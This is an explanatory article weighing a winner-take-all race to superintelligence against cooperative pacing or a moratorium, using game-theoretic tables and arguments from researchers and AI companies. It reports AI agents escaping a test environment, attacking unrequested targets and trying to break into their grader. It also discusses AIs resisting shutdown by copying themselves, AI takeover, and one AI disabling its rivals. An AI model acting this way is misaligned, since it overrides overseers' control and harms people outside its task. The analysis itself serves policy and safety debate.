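# Is a fast race to superintelligence with one winner safer than a slower, cooperative path?

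## What are the two paths, and what does "safer" mean here?

Several companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, are trying to build artificial intelligence that outperforms people at almost all mental tasks. Researchers, executives and officials disagree about how the world should get there. One camp holds that whoever arrives first may gain lasting power over everyone else, so a careful developer should hurry. Another camp wants the rivals to agree on limits and move more slowly, because it thinks racing creates much of the danger. Each camp calls its own path safer, but they often have different dangers in mind.

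### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as people. One such system could do both an accountant's job and a chemist's desk work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. US government documents now use the word much more loosely. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" wherever it used to write "AI".

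Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. This is hard partly because training rewards a system for what it does, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. In a small-scale alignment failure in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) recounts that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the "grader" that scored their work. Nobody was hurt, but Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries about a later swarm with the same faults and greater abilities.

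Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Here a fast takeoff means weeks or months and a slow one means years or more. Older texts draw the lines elsewhere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reserved "fast" for minutes to days and "slow" for decades or centuries. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to that book, sets out Bostrom's simple equation for the process:

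rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, raises optimisation power because each better system adds to the effort behind the next. How much it adds depends on how much of the work the system does. The guide gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its working time, which barely speeds up the next improvement. If Google's products did nearly all of the staff's work, the same 10% would make the company almost 10% more productive, and the next improvement would come noticeably sooner. Amodei believes that AI's growing ability to build its successors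 has been the main cause of faster progress since about the summer of 2026.

A lead is how far the front-runner is ahead of a rival, measured in months or in capability. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). How large a four-month lead is in capability depends on the pace of progress. If capability on some scale doubles every year, a developer four months ahead has a system about 1.26 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the system is 16 times as capable.

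An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it is strong enough to overpower all others. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this depends on the opposition, so a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. There are no clean examples at the scale of the whole world, and readers of KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, argued over the historical candidates. One proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, each begun by a few hundred men. Others answered that the Spanish owed much of their success to epidemics, hostage-taking and thousands of local allies. Readers also disagreed about the American atomic monopoly of 1945, since the Soviet Union had already survived losing most of its industry to Germany.

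The last term is the safety-speed trade-off, the amount of progress a developer gives up for each unit of safety it adds. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had put off pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, for its next generation of models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement of a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It is far harder to measure how much safety such a delay adds than how much time it takes.

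### Two paths, four combinations

The first path is a winner-take-all race, in which whoever finishes first gets nearly all the benefit. Each developer sets its own speed, and none can impose limits on the others. A team can plausibly improve its chances of winning by relaxing its safety precautions, as an EA Forum entry on AI races points out, and the prize is large enough to make that tempting.

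Actual competition may not fit this picture. Law professors Arbel and Tokson object that the contest between the United States and China has no finish line, because knowledge leaks and laggards catch up. They accept that recursive self-improvement could in principle produce a durable lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to get in the way. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that coming second matters little if AI is like electricity or the automobile, and that if AI is so powerful that coming first settles everything, alignment is what the competitors should worry about.

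On the second path, rivals agree on limits and have some way to check that the others keep to them. The mildest version is pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without stopping. Amodei's September 2026 plan is an example. It would place outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then have companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and speed limits, and have democratic governments seek terms with authoritarian ones. A moratorium, an agreed halt to building superintelligence, goes much further. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that governments build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work on demand, and eventually use them, possibly for decades.

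"Slow" is relative here. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed that the United States and China agree to a slowdown. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), it would still feel faster than any period in human history.

People often treat speed and cooperation as one choice. They are two, and all four combinations are possible:

| | Rivals do not cooperate | Rivals cooperate |
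|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Winner-take-all race | Joint project at full speed |
| **Slow** | One developer holds back alone, or threats keep everyone slow | Agreed pacing or a moratorium |

A fast joint project would pool the rivals' money, staff and chips and work as fast as possible. The research group Forethought has explored an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international organisation that ran early communications satellites. *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026) weighs the case for having an international project at all. Forethought prefers a coalition of democratic governments that would offer countries outside it large benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. Such a coalition would end the race among its members, but it would still have a reason to hurry as long as a capable outsider kept building.

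A slow lone leader is a front-runner that uses part of its lead for safety work without any promise from the others. Anthropic's delay is a modest real example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. In Martin's reading, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations), doing much more of this is difficult because the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma: each would accept restraint by all but fears being the only one to hold back.

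Progress can also be slow while relations are openly hostile. Barnett and Scher describe a world where countries hold back AI development by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. This deterrence depends on an awkward level of security, tight enough to keep models away from terrorists but loose enough for rival states to see what is being built and sabotage it.

In late 2026 the American companies in the race include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. All five signed a White House accord on self-regulation in September, as did the chip designer Nvidia. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax are some months behind. The Trump administration describes a race for "global dominance" in its AI Action Plan, whereas Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they warn that American talk of a race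 could push Beijing into one. The American position is itself mixed, since Washington has loosened some of its controls on selling advanced chips to China. The heads of several leading American companies called for a slowdown in September, but their companies continued developing AI.

### Four harms that "safer" can refer to

Researchers in the field discuss loss of control to misaligned AI more than any other harm. A superintelligence could harm people without hating them. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with engineers whose hydroelectric project floods an anthill, even though they have nothing against ants. Switching the system off might not work, because being switched off would defeat almost any goal it had, and it could copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it on.

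*Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that who builds the system doesn't matter for this harm, because nobody yet understands these systems well enough for good intentions to help. Amodei holds nearly the opposite view, that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices developers make. Much of the case for a careful winner depends on which view is right, because if care makes little difference at the present state of knowledge, a careful front-runner is about as dangerous as a reckless one.

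Rivals could go to war before anyone builds a superintelligence. A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage has a motive to attack before that happens, and states have fought preventive wars for that reason. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that superintelligence would lead to such a war, since leaders may dismiss it as science fiction and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But they think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if the other's AI systems were visibly improving themselves. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a crisis to start.

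The third harm is permanent rule by one group. A perfectly aligned superintelligence that obeyed a dictator would produce it without any technical failure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays made a well-known case for America racing to build superintelligence, feared that the technology could make totalitarian government last. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home. Forethought raises a milder worry, that after a large enough intelligence explosion the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone planning it. Who wins the race matters a great deal for this harm, unlike for loss of control as the pessimists describe it.

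Delay also does harm. Amodei expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes about a father who died of an illness that became curable a few years later. On a slower path, more families would lose someone this way. The loss is permanent for those who die waiting, but for the world as a whole it is mostly temporary, unlike extinction or permanent tyranny.

Barnett and Scher rated four scenarios on the first three of these harms and on misuse, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons:

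| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project racing for dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies under light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" covers permanent authoritarian rule and other harmful conditions that the world could not undo. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt. They leave out lost benefits, which appear only in a separate list of the halt's drawbacks. They are useful for showing that a path can reduce one harm while increasing another. Compared with lightly regulated private competition, the national project is rated lower for misuse, because one authority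 controls the safeguards and fewer people have access to the models. It is rated higher for war and lock-in, largely because of that same concentration of control. Threats of sabotage reduce the danger of losing control by slowing everyone down, but they can escalate into fighting.

A lone developer that slows down also faces this kind of trade-off. Its own system becomes less likely to be misaligned, but a less careful rival becomes more likely to finish first. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, an earlier essay by Amodei asked democracies to go fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. These two demands conflict whenever care takes time. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has chosen speed over caution for military AI. Arbel and Tokson quote an instruction to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than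 "imperfect alignment".

Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about which path is safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast race carries a 10% chance of losing control to AI and a 5% chance of permanent tyranny, while a slower path carries a 5% chance of losing control and a 15% chance of tyranny, because it gives an autocracy time to catch up. Someone who thinks tyranny is as bad as extinction will score the risk at 15 for the race and 20 for the slower path, and prefer the race. Someone who thinks tyranny is a quarter as bad will score them at 11.25 and 8.75, and prefer the slower path. Counting the benefits lost through delay would shift both people somewhat towards the race.

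## Why would the best race and the worst race look alike?

In the invented figures above, a fast race had the same chance of ending in loss of control whoever was ahead. A supporter of racing might object that this is wrong, because a careful winner should be much safer than a careless one. According to the "best case looks like worst case" argument, however, fear of losing would make the careful developer behave like the careless one for nearly the whole race, so its good intentions would have little effect on the system it built.

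### The argument step by step

Different writers have supplied different parts of the argument, which runs as follows:

1. A small lead is decisive. Whoever builds superintelligence first, even by a few months, gains lasting power over everyone else.
2. Safety costs time. A developer that tests and corrects its systems thoroughly finishes later than one that doesn't.
3. A careful developer expects a careless rival to lose control of the system or to misuse it, so it badly wants to win.
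4. To win, it has to move as fast as the careless rival, which means giving up most of the care that would have slowed it down.
5. Until the race is over, a good race and a bad race therefore show the same speed, secrecy and thin testing.

Premise 1 comes from supporters of racing. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would not need to produce "godlike" inventions to be militarily decisive. Within a few years, he says, a billion AI scientists and rapidly multiplying robot factories would leave older armed forces hopelessly behind. Premise 3 goes back at least to the origins of OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*,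 which draws on the later lawsuit between the two men.

In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander told the story behind premise 2. He was criticising OpenAI, which had just announced that it would share its work so that no single company would control powerful AI. He imagined a race between two researchers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy the human race, and tests the system until confident that it is safe. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and only wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves years, so Dr. Amoral "will win any fair fight".

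Alexander had hoped that Dr. Good would have an advantage. If the best researchers understood the danger, they would join Dr. Good, and the stronger team would have time to work on safety. Open publication removes this advantage because Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch the system on while Dr. Good is still testing. The most careless person with a big enough computer then determines how fast everyone moves.

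By the end of the essay, Alexander comes close to premise 4. People in the field had described growing competition, and he could no longer see how any Dr. Good would both keep pace and stay careful. By definition, Dr. Good tests for as long as necessary. A Dr. Good who tests less to win has started to behave like Dr. Amoral, and one who refuses to test less will lose unless something else gives Dr. Good an advantage.

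The essay reached the people it criticised. Messages published by Internal Tech Emails show that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Musk a link to it and asked for counter-arguments. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, summarised the worry that if takeoff is fast and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. In the meantime, he thought sharing was the right strategy because it helped with recruitment, according to VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk*.

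Secrecy was a safety measure in this plan. A careless company would keep the same secrets to protect its profits, so an outsider couldn't tell from the secrecy which company was being careful.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When people say that the two races look alike, they may mean any of these:

- **Pressure:** rivals push careful and careless developers equally hard to cut corners.
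- **Appearance:** an observer can't tell, before the end, which kind of race is under way.
- **Conditions:** the circumstances in which winning is worth most are also those in which control is hardest.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. Two developers under the same pressure might respond differently, and an inspector might notice the difference. A developer with no rivals feels no pressure to hurry, but could still mistake a dangerous system for a safe one. The claim about conditions is about the technology itself, and would hold even if every developer were careful.

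In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios for how hard alignment turns out to be "might look like optimistic scenarios" until very powerful systems exist. In optimistic scenarios, existing training methods are already largely good enough. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic compares judging such systems to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can't spot a grandmaster's.

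Anthropic compares two possible worlds here, whereas the race argument compares two developers. The warning still implies a limit to what inspection can achieve. An inspector could confirm that a developer runs many tests and acts on the results without knowing whether those tests would catch a system that behaves well only until it is powerful.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and others, illustrates how two races can look alike. Its "race" and "slowdown" endings both continue the same story. The writers found the slowdown ending harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from what they call "a rather difficult situation". The scenario isn't evidence that real races would look alike, since the writers chose where the story would divide.

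*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a winner-take-all race in which one AI cripples rivals only slightly behind it and then decides the whole future. That future will probably be good by human standards if the AI is well aligned, but if it is misaligned, extinction may be the least bad outcome.

### Why the biggest prize comes with the biggest danger

Alexander later argued for the claim about conditions in his Astral Codex Ten essay comparing AI with electricity and cars. With most technologies, the laggard has a slightly worse version of what the front-runner has. When the United States invented stealth bombers, its rivals had planes that were slightly less stealthy. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had the bomb or did not, with no slightly worse version that could destroy half a city.

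A two-year gap in AI normally leaves the side that is behind with somewhat weaker models, as with the bombers. Alexander thinks AI would resemble the nuclear bomb only in a very fast takeoff driven by recursive self-improvement. In such a takeoff, people could go to sleep with China six months ahead and wake up to find it had fusion power and starships. But developers make a system safe by finding its faults at one level of ability before they move to the next. If a system jumps a million levels overnight, they have no chance to do this, so the winner of the one race really worth winning probably can't control the system it has built.

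This last step depends on the takeoff being extremely fast. A takeoff lasting several months might still give the front-runner a decisive advantage while leaving some time to find and fix faults. Alignment work on weaker systems might also carry over to stronger ones. The argument becomes weaker the wider the range of speeds that are fast enough to win but slow enough to control.

Alexander makes an exception for someone who has worked out how to align AI. It would be good for that person to win, though better for every developer to use the solution. Otherwise, Alexander thinks it matters little who wins, because a ruler whom nobody can overthrow has no reason to put people in camps, and there would be more than enough wealth for everyone. He thought that Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all met the low bar of not being sadists. People who fear permanent dictatorship will not find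 this very reassuring, since everyone else would depend on one ruler's decency and have no remedy if it failed.

When he wrote that essay, Alexander doubted that a fast takeoff was likely, because shortages of computing power often limit progress. *AI 2027* depicts a much faster takeoff than he expected then, in which AI systems make research ten times as fast and misaligned superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. By Alexander's reasoning, a higher chance of a fast takeoff makes racing both more tempting and more dangerous.

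In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply similar reasoning to states. They accept the two assumptions behind an American race against China and work out what else follows from them. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

The advantage would be decisive only if the winner's military power jumped and it could defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents. With gradual progress, other states would build their own systems and keep up. Katzke and Futerman consider whether a front-runner could slowly build a permanent lead, but think it unlikely because the losing states would see it coming and interfere, and the technology would spread across borders in the meantime.

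A sudden leap also raises the danger of preventive war. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid it:

- China doesn't realise what superintelligence could do. But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- The United States keeps its project secret. This would be very hard, given the data centres, electricity and supply chains involved.
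- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and the safety margin that American speed was meant to provide is gone.

Espionage presents a similar problem. China keeps up if its spies can steal the model's weights, and has more reason to use force if they can't.

The assumptions also make losing control of the system worse and more likely. A system that could overpower China's armed forces could overpower America's too. The sudden jump in capability that made it decisive would leave little time to develop new safety methods, and methods that had worked on much weaker systems might stop working. Even a controlled system could end American democracy, because the few officials or executives in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans as America had over China.

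Katzke and Futerman have a good reply to anyone who accepts their starting assumptions, but they overstate one conclusion. They say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, yet later conclude that its probability is high. Their reasoning shows only that loss of control is more likely if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage than if it doesn't. That would be true whether the risk rose from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%.

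Even a serious danger doesn't always stop a state from racing, as Katzke and Futerman's own example shows. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States holds back. Suppose it also considers a Chinese superintelligence as disastrous as losing control of its own, whether or not China can control it. The United States will then build, because holding back carries twice the risk of disaster. If China makes the same estimates about the United States, it will build too. If either country became confident that the other's chance of building had fallen below 10%, it would do better to hold back. Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

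Whether racing pays depends on how fast takeoff is and how hard alignment is:

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | Racing gains the most. The winner gets lasting power and can use it, so it matters a great deal who wins. | Racing gains nothing. The first system escapes control, and hurrying brings this forward. |
| **Slow takeoff** | Racing gains an ordinary commercial or military advantage. Rivals catch up and several similar systems coexist. | Racing gains little and uses up time in which developers could have found faults in weaker systems. |

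The case for racing rests mainly on takeoff being fast and alignment being easy, both at once. Alexander acknowledged in a 2015 essay that if an AI could outgrow the US military in a very short time and still do as it was told, people really would have to worry about a villain getting it first. The claim about conditions is, in effect, that this combination is unlikely, because fast takeoff is a large part of what makes alignment hard.

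### Thin ice and suicide races

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, writing in Time in 2023, compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully. But one person thinks that Bob might sprint, and that it would be better to sprint first, more carefully than Bob. It doesn't matter who sprinted more carefully if the ice breaks.

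The analogy works only if speed causes most of the harm. If a careful developer can move fast and still be much safer than Bob, racing may be reasonable. Grace lists other factors, including how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one developer's safety work protects everyone, and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster.

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, had already put some of this into numbers. In a simple arms race, building weapons costs 1 unit, and a player who has weapons when the other doesn't takes 10 units from them. In a "suicide race", everyone loses 10 units if anybody builds. In an intermediate game, building carries a 50% chance of that disaster and otherwise works like the arms race. Your average payoffs are:

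| | Nobody builds | Only you build | Only your rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arms race** | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| **50% chance of disaster** | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| **Suicide race** | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

In the arms race, you should build no matter what your rival does, and in the suicide race, you should never build. With a 50% chance of disaster, you should do what your rival does. With Grace's other numbers unchanged, building is always the better choice when the chance of disaster is below 45% and never the better choice when it is above 90%. Between those figures, building is better only if your rival is building too. Two developers in that range can race at full speed because each expects the other to continue, even though each would rather stop if the other did.

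The thresholds depend on the made-up payoffs. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post with a similar model, gives an example in which disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. In that example, building while a rival holds back is no longer worthwhile once the chance of disaster reaches 10%.

One of Grace's more detailed models contradicts premise 4. In it, a careful developer faces a rival that puts all its effort into speed, and unaligned AGI brings a 7% chance of doom and another 7% chance of a permanently mediocre outcome. The careful developer should put all its effort into safety, even though this cuts its chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. The rival also gets half the benefit of that safety work, and it is better for the rival to win with some safety than for the careful developer to win with none. Grace admits that the models probably aren't very good,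 and the result would change if the rival ignored the safety work or never saw it. Still, the model shows that a careful developer need not copy a careless one, even when the careless one is racing.

Developers' haste is weak evidence about whether hurrying is in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines several cities rushing to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The other cities' haste shows that they hope for treasure, but it isn't evidence that the horses contain any.

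In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2024) also calls the contest a suicide race. He is criticizing Amodei's earlier proposal that a coalition of democracies should get ahead quickly, then use military superiority and an offer of shared benefits to get other countries to go along. Tegmark writes that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, whereas both sides in a suicide race lose massively if either finishes. When a commission advising Congress recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024, he used the same term for that plan in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024).

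Tegmark's argument depends on his forecast that developers will learn to build AGI before they learn to control it. His evidence is that most alignment training teaches language models what not to say, which may leave their goals unchanged, and that leading companies spend much less on control than on capabilities. This evidence is reason for worry, but it doesn't prove that a solution will come too late. Tegmark also challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He notes that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree with him that smarter-than-human AI could take over, and that they differ from him mainly in expecting to keep control of it.

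Tegmark proposes instead that countries press ahead with "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, and block AGI until its developers can quantify its safety, as jet engine makers must. This removes the reason to race only if tool AI provides most of what people want from AGI, and a government that expects AGI to bring military dominance would probably doubt that it does.

### Where the argument breaks down

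Premise 4 fails if the careful developer is far enough ahead. Suppose thorough testing takes 12 months. A developer with an 18-month lead can do all of it and still finish first, but one with a 4-month lead can do only a third before losing its lead. If the lead is long enough, the good race would look different from the bad one near the end, because the front-runner would slow down. This happens in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where the leading company discovers that its most capable model is misaligned and shuts it down. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a variant in which two rivals are only one month behind, which seemed closer to the real contest at the start of 2026. A company with a one-month lead has much less room to stop.

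A large lead carries a risk when the race is between states. By Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, a rival that still hopes to win has less reason to attack. A lead long enough for thorough testing may also convince the rival that it has lost. Companies in the same country don't face this risk, since they can't bomb one another's data centres. But they may not know how far ahead they are, and a careful company that underestimates its lead will rush unnecessarily.

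If alignment is easy, premise 2 fails, because good safety work takes little time. A careful race and a careless race could look identical, and neither would end in loss of control. The winner's values would then matter most, and someone who feared a dictator's victory could reasonably want to race. But developers can't easily tell whether alignment is easy. Anthropic concluded in 2023 that it should assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence to rule that out.

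Careful and careless developers may also differ in ways that an inspector could see, such as how much computing power each uses for safety or how often each has delayed a model after finding a fault. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and initially used it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. This restraint visibly distinguished Anthropic from a company that releases whatever it has, but it was temporary. Anthropic began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

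Some signs of care are harder to fake than others. A careless developer can easily publish a safety policy, but a long delay would sacrifice what it cares about most. Willingness to share safety methods is also informative. Tegmark argues that a company with a working method for controlling AGI should want its competitors to use it, because losing to a rival that can control its AGI is better than losing to one that can't. Observers can therefore distinguish a company that keeps its capabilities research secret but publishes its safety methods from one that hides everything.

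Inspectors can't see most of this without access, and the secrecy that Sutskever recommended keeps them out along with Dr. Amoral. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside each company would ease this conflict between secrecy and inspection, because an evaluator can confirm that a company tests its models properly without revealing how it builds them.

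## Why might one fast winner be safer?

Supporters of racing focus more on what happens after someone wins, whereas the "best case looks like worst case" argument mostly concerns what developers do beforehand. They argue that a careful developer that controlled the first superintelligence could stop everyone else from building an unsafe one, without having to trust any rival's promises. They also say that waiting lets more competitors enter the race, leads to more deaths and could give China the lead.

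### A careful winner could stop the others

One short period of high risk may be better than decades of lower risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nobody wins and each year there is a 2% chance that some careless developer loses control of a superintelligence. Over 30 years, the total risk reaches about 45%. A race with a 25% risk would be safer, provided the winner then permanently stopped careless projects. Someone can therefore take the dangers of AI seriously and still want to race.

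The most direct reply is that no careful winner is available. According to *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, alignment would normally take a lot of trial and error, and superintelligence leaves no room for error. Physicists understood the Chernobyl reactor, and its operators had safety manuals, though they neglected them. AI engineers have neither that understanding nor such manuals. If this is right, the risk of racing is close to 100% and no later benefit can justify it. If alignment is merely difficult, the reply is weaker, because in the example above racing is the safer choice at any risk below 45%.

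The comparison also changes if rivals can reduce the yearly risk by agreement. At 0.5% a year, the total risk over 30 years is about 14%, and the race becomes the more dangerous choice.

Beren's blog post *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* points out a further difficulty. Many of the precautions that would stop a misaligned AI from taking over, such as better computer security, would also stop an aligned AI from protecting the world by shutting down its misaligned competitors.

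### Waiting could bring a worse race

Only a few companies in two countries can train the most capable models today. As chips get cheaper and methods spread, more groups will be able to train them. Some defenders of arms races therefore argue that racing early can be better, while there are few competitors. Two or three rivals can watch and bargain with one another more easily than twenty can. On this view, if the United States and the Soviet Union had both been slow to build nuclear weapons, many countries might have got them at about the same time, which could have been more dangerous than a standoff between two.

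An early race also takes place on weaker hardware. A badly designed AI can do only limited damage if there is little computing power to run it on, so developers have a chance to learn from the mistake. If they discover the same design after decades of hardware progress, its first failure could be far worse.

This argument works only if the front-runner expects to win a race that starts now, a worse race later is unavoidable, and the winner has good intentions and keeps them. Defenders of early races suggest that the United States might have met these conditions after 1945 if it had kept building up its forces and used them as leverage to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. It is far from clear that this would have worked. Many people at the time also seem to have expected capitalism and communism to coexist, so they had no reason to think a worse race was coming.

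Starting early can also prompt another country to compete. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, argues in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* that the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led the Soviet Union to build its own arsenal. An American crash programme for superintelligence could likewise lead China to start its own.

A milder strategy would be to openly build up enough talent, chips and electricity to win a race. Rivals may decide not to compete if they believe the advantage will last. But if they think they can catch up, the buildup may spur them to race, as the Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite did to the United States in 1957.

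### One system or many?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether Western countries should merge their AGI efforts. In the debate that followed, one critic compared each project to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are aligned AIs, others are misaligned, and nobody can be sure which kind they have drawn. More projects mean more draws, which raises the chance that somebody draws a misaligned AI, even if no project is under pressure to hurry.

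The critic assumed that destroying is easier than protecting, because people are easy to kill and an AI could extort the few whose cooperation it needed. An aligned AI might therefore offer little protection against a misaligned one that arrived three months later. The critic also argued that having more projects can make theft more likely, even if each project is harder to steal from. If hackers have a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project, but a 33% chance against each of three separate projects, they have a 70% chance of stealing at least one of the three.

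Defenders of having several projects replied that one good project among them might save everybody. It could publish an alignment method that the others could copy, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads AI systems to plot against their developers. With a single project, everything depends on its competence. One defender later came to think two projects were probably better than either one or six.

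In a draft paper on what they call the "polarity problem", the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also prefer several systems to one. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of an aligned ruler, but if many systems coexist, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side. People might then survive as part of a coalition, much as small states gain influence through alliances. They think having many systems is probably safer, unless the systems fight long wars in which people become civilian casualties.

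The urn argument and this thought experiment use the same arithmetic but make opposite assumptions about attack and defence. Suppose that each system independently has a 10% chance of being misaligned:

| Number of systems | Chance of disaster if one misaligned system can cause it | Chance of disaster if one aligned system can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

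Real systems would not be independent, because developers use similar training methods and hire from the same pool of researchers. A fault in one system is therefore likely to appear in the others. If all the systems turned out aligned or misaligned together, the risk would be 10% no matter how many there were.

It may also be impossible for several systems to coexist. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the first AI prepares an attack on the second while the second prepares a defence. The first AI ends up alone if:

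attack time < lag + defence time

In this model, the lag is how much later the second AI starts. A single winner is practically certain if the lag averages 60 days, an attack takes about 6 days to prepare and a defence takes about 3. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the second AI will almost always have its defence ready in time, so the chance of a single winner falls to 0.3%. The length of takeoff makes no difference because both AIs need the same amount of time for it.

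Beren expects several systems to coexist, with the large advantage that developers get more than one try at aligning them. Alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 (OpenAI's 2023 language model) without seeing it or anything like it. Developers later practised on its predecessors and found methods that worked reasonably well. In a world of many AIs, a faulty one might do limited harm before better ones replaced it, and the others could contain it much as societies contain criminals. But competition could also weaken alignment, because an AI that spends some of its resources on helping people will grow more slowly than one that spends everything on growth.

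Beren argues that one AI could escape this competition only if its capabilities doubled in much less time than its lead lasts. If training each successor takes three to six months, a front-runner with a six-month lead gets only one or two improvements before its rivals reach the same stage. The rivals could also join forces against it.

Someone can want many AI systems and still favor a fast race. As Beren notes, a person who thinks a single AI ruler would be bad has a reason to race even with no hope of winning, because the winner has less time to take over if a competitor is close behind.

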